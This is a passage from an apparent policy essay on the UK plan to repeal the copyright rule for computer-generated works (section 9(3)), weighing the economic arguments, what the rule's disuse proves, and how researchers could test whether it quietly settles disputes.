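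The argument that computer-generated works are cheap to make also weakens as the work gets bigger. A company might pay heavily for the computing needed to have a team of AI agents write a program over several weeks, and a rival that copied the program would avoid that expense. Repeal would remove copyright from any program without a human author. Many firms could still protect their code through contracts or by keeping it on their own servers, and most software probably still has human authors. But the department concedes that it does not know how copyright will affect the use of AI as autonomous agents spread, and this is where its economic argument is weakest.

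Many respondents also wanted repeal so that human creators would not have to compete with machines, but repeal would not prevent that competition. The image service would still produce pictures of herons, and anyone could copy them for free. Repeal could help artists by giving buyers who want exclusive rights a reason to hire them. If the tea company wanted a picture that its rivals could not use, it would be safer to hire an illustrator.

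A few opponents of repeal also predicted that AI would appeal less to users who could not protect the output, and saw this as a loss. Nobody knows how many buyers care about exclusivity. Some would probably have a designer rework an AI-generated picture until the designer could claim to be its author, which would give designers some work, though less than a full commission.

### What disuse proves

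The government treats the lack of evidence that the rule is used as a reason to remove it. That is reasonable if the rule is useless, but a good ownership rule can also produce little evidence of use, because people don't need to go to court over ownership when it is clear who owns something.

Section 9(3) can settle disputes in advance only if people can predict what it requires, and lawyers disagree about who the arranger is and whether a computer-generated work can have copyright at all. The same words about arrangements are better understood for films and sound recordings, but they have still led to a series of reported cases since the 1990s. If people relied on section 9(3) nearly as much, more than one English court would probably have had to interpret it.

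However, judgments do not record every dispute. In *THJ v Sheridan*, both sides relied on section 9(3) in their written cases. If they had settled before trial, outsiders would not have known the rule had come up.

Litigation is also slow. Nova got its judgment about four years after it launched Pocket Money, and the appeal ruling in *THJ* came nearly eight years after Mr Sheridan's licence ended. Image generators have been widely available to the public only since 2022, so the first serious British disputes over the pictures they produce may not have reached trial yet. The small number of cases before then is poor evidence of how much people will need the rule now.

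Researchers could find or collect better evidence. In England, outsiders can usually obtain the parties' statements of case from the court, even in claims that later settle. The government's 2021 question about licences and foreign markets was also worth asking, but a voluntary consultation was a poor way to answer it, because a business may benefit from a background rule without noticing it. Researchers would have to read the contracts themselves.

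| Where to look | If the rule is useless | If it settles disputes quietly |
|---|---|---|
| Court files in claims that settled | Hardly any mention section 9(3) | Claimants rely on it and defendants give way |
| Lawyers' letters demanding that copying stop | They ignore the rule or claim a human author | They cite the rule, and the copying stops |
| Contracts for the same AI output in the UK and the United States | Same terms and prices | Buyers pay more for exclusive rights in the UK |
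| Business behaviour since March 2026 | No change | Firms add human work or object to repeal |

None of these tests is perfect. Identical contracts, for example, might only mean that an international company uses one template everywhere. Evidence that businesses had started bringing in designers because of the March announcement would be more persuasive, since they would be paying to replace something they expected to lose.

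The government has not announced any study of this kind. Its separate work on labelling may help a little, because reliable labels on wholly AI-generated content would let researchers estimate how many works might fall under section 9(3). Researchers would still have to find out whether the owners had ever tried to stop anyone from copying those works.
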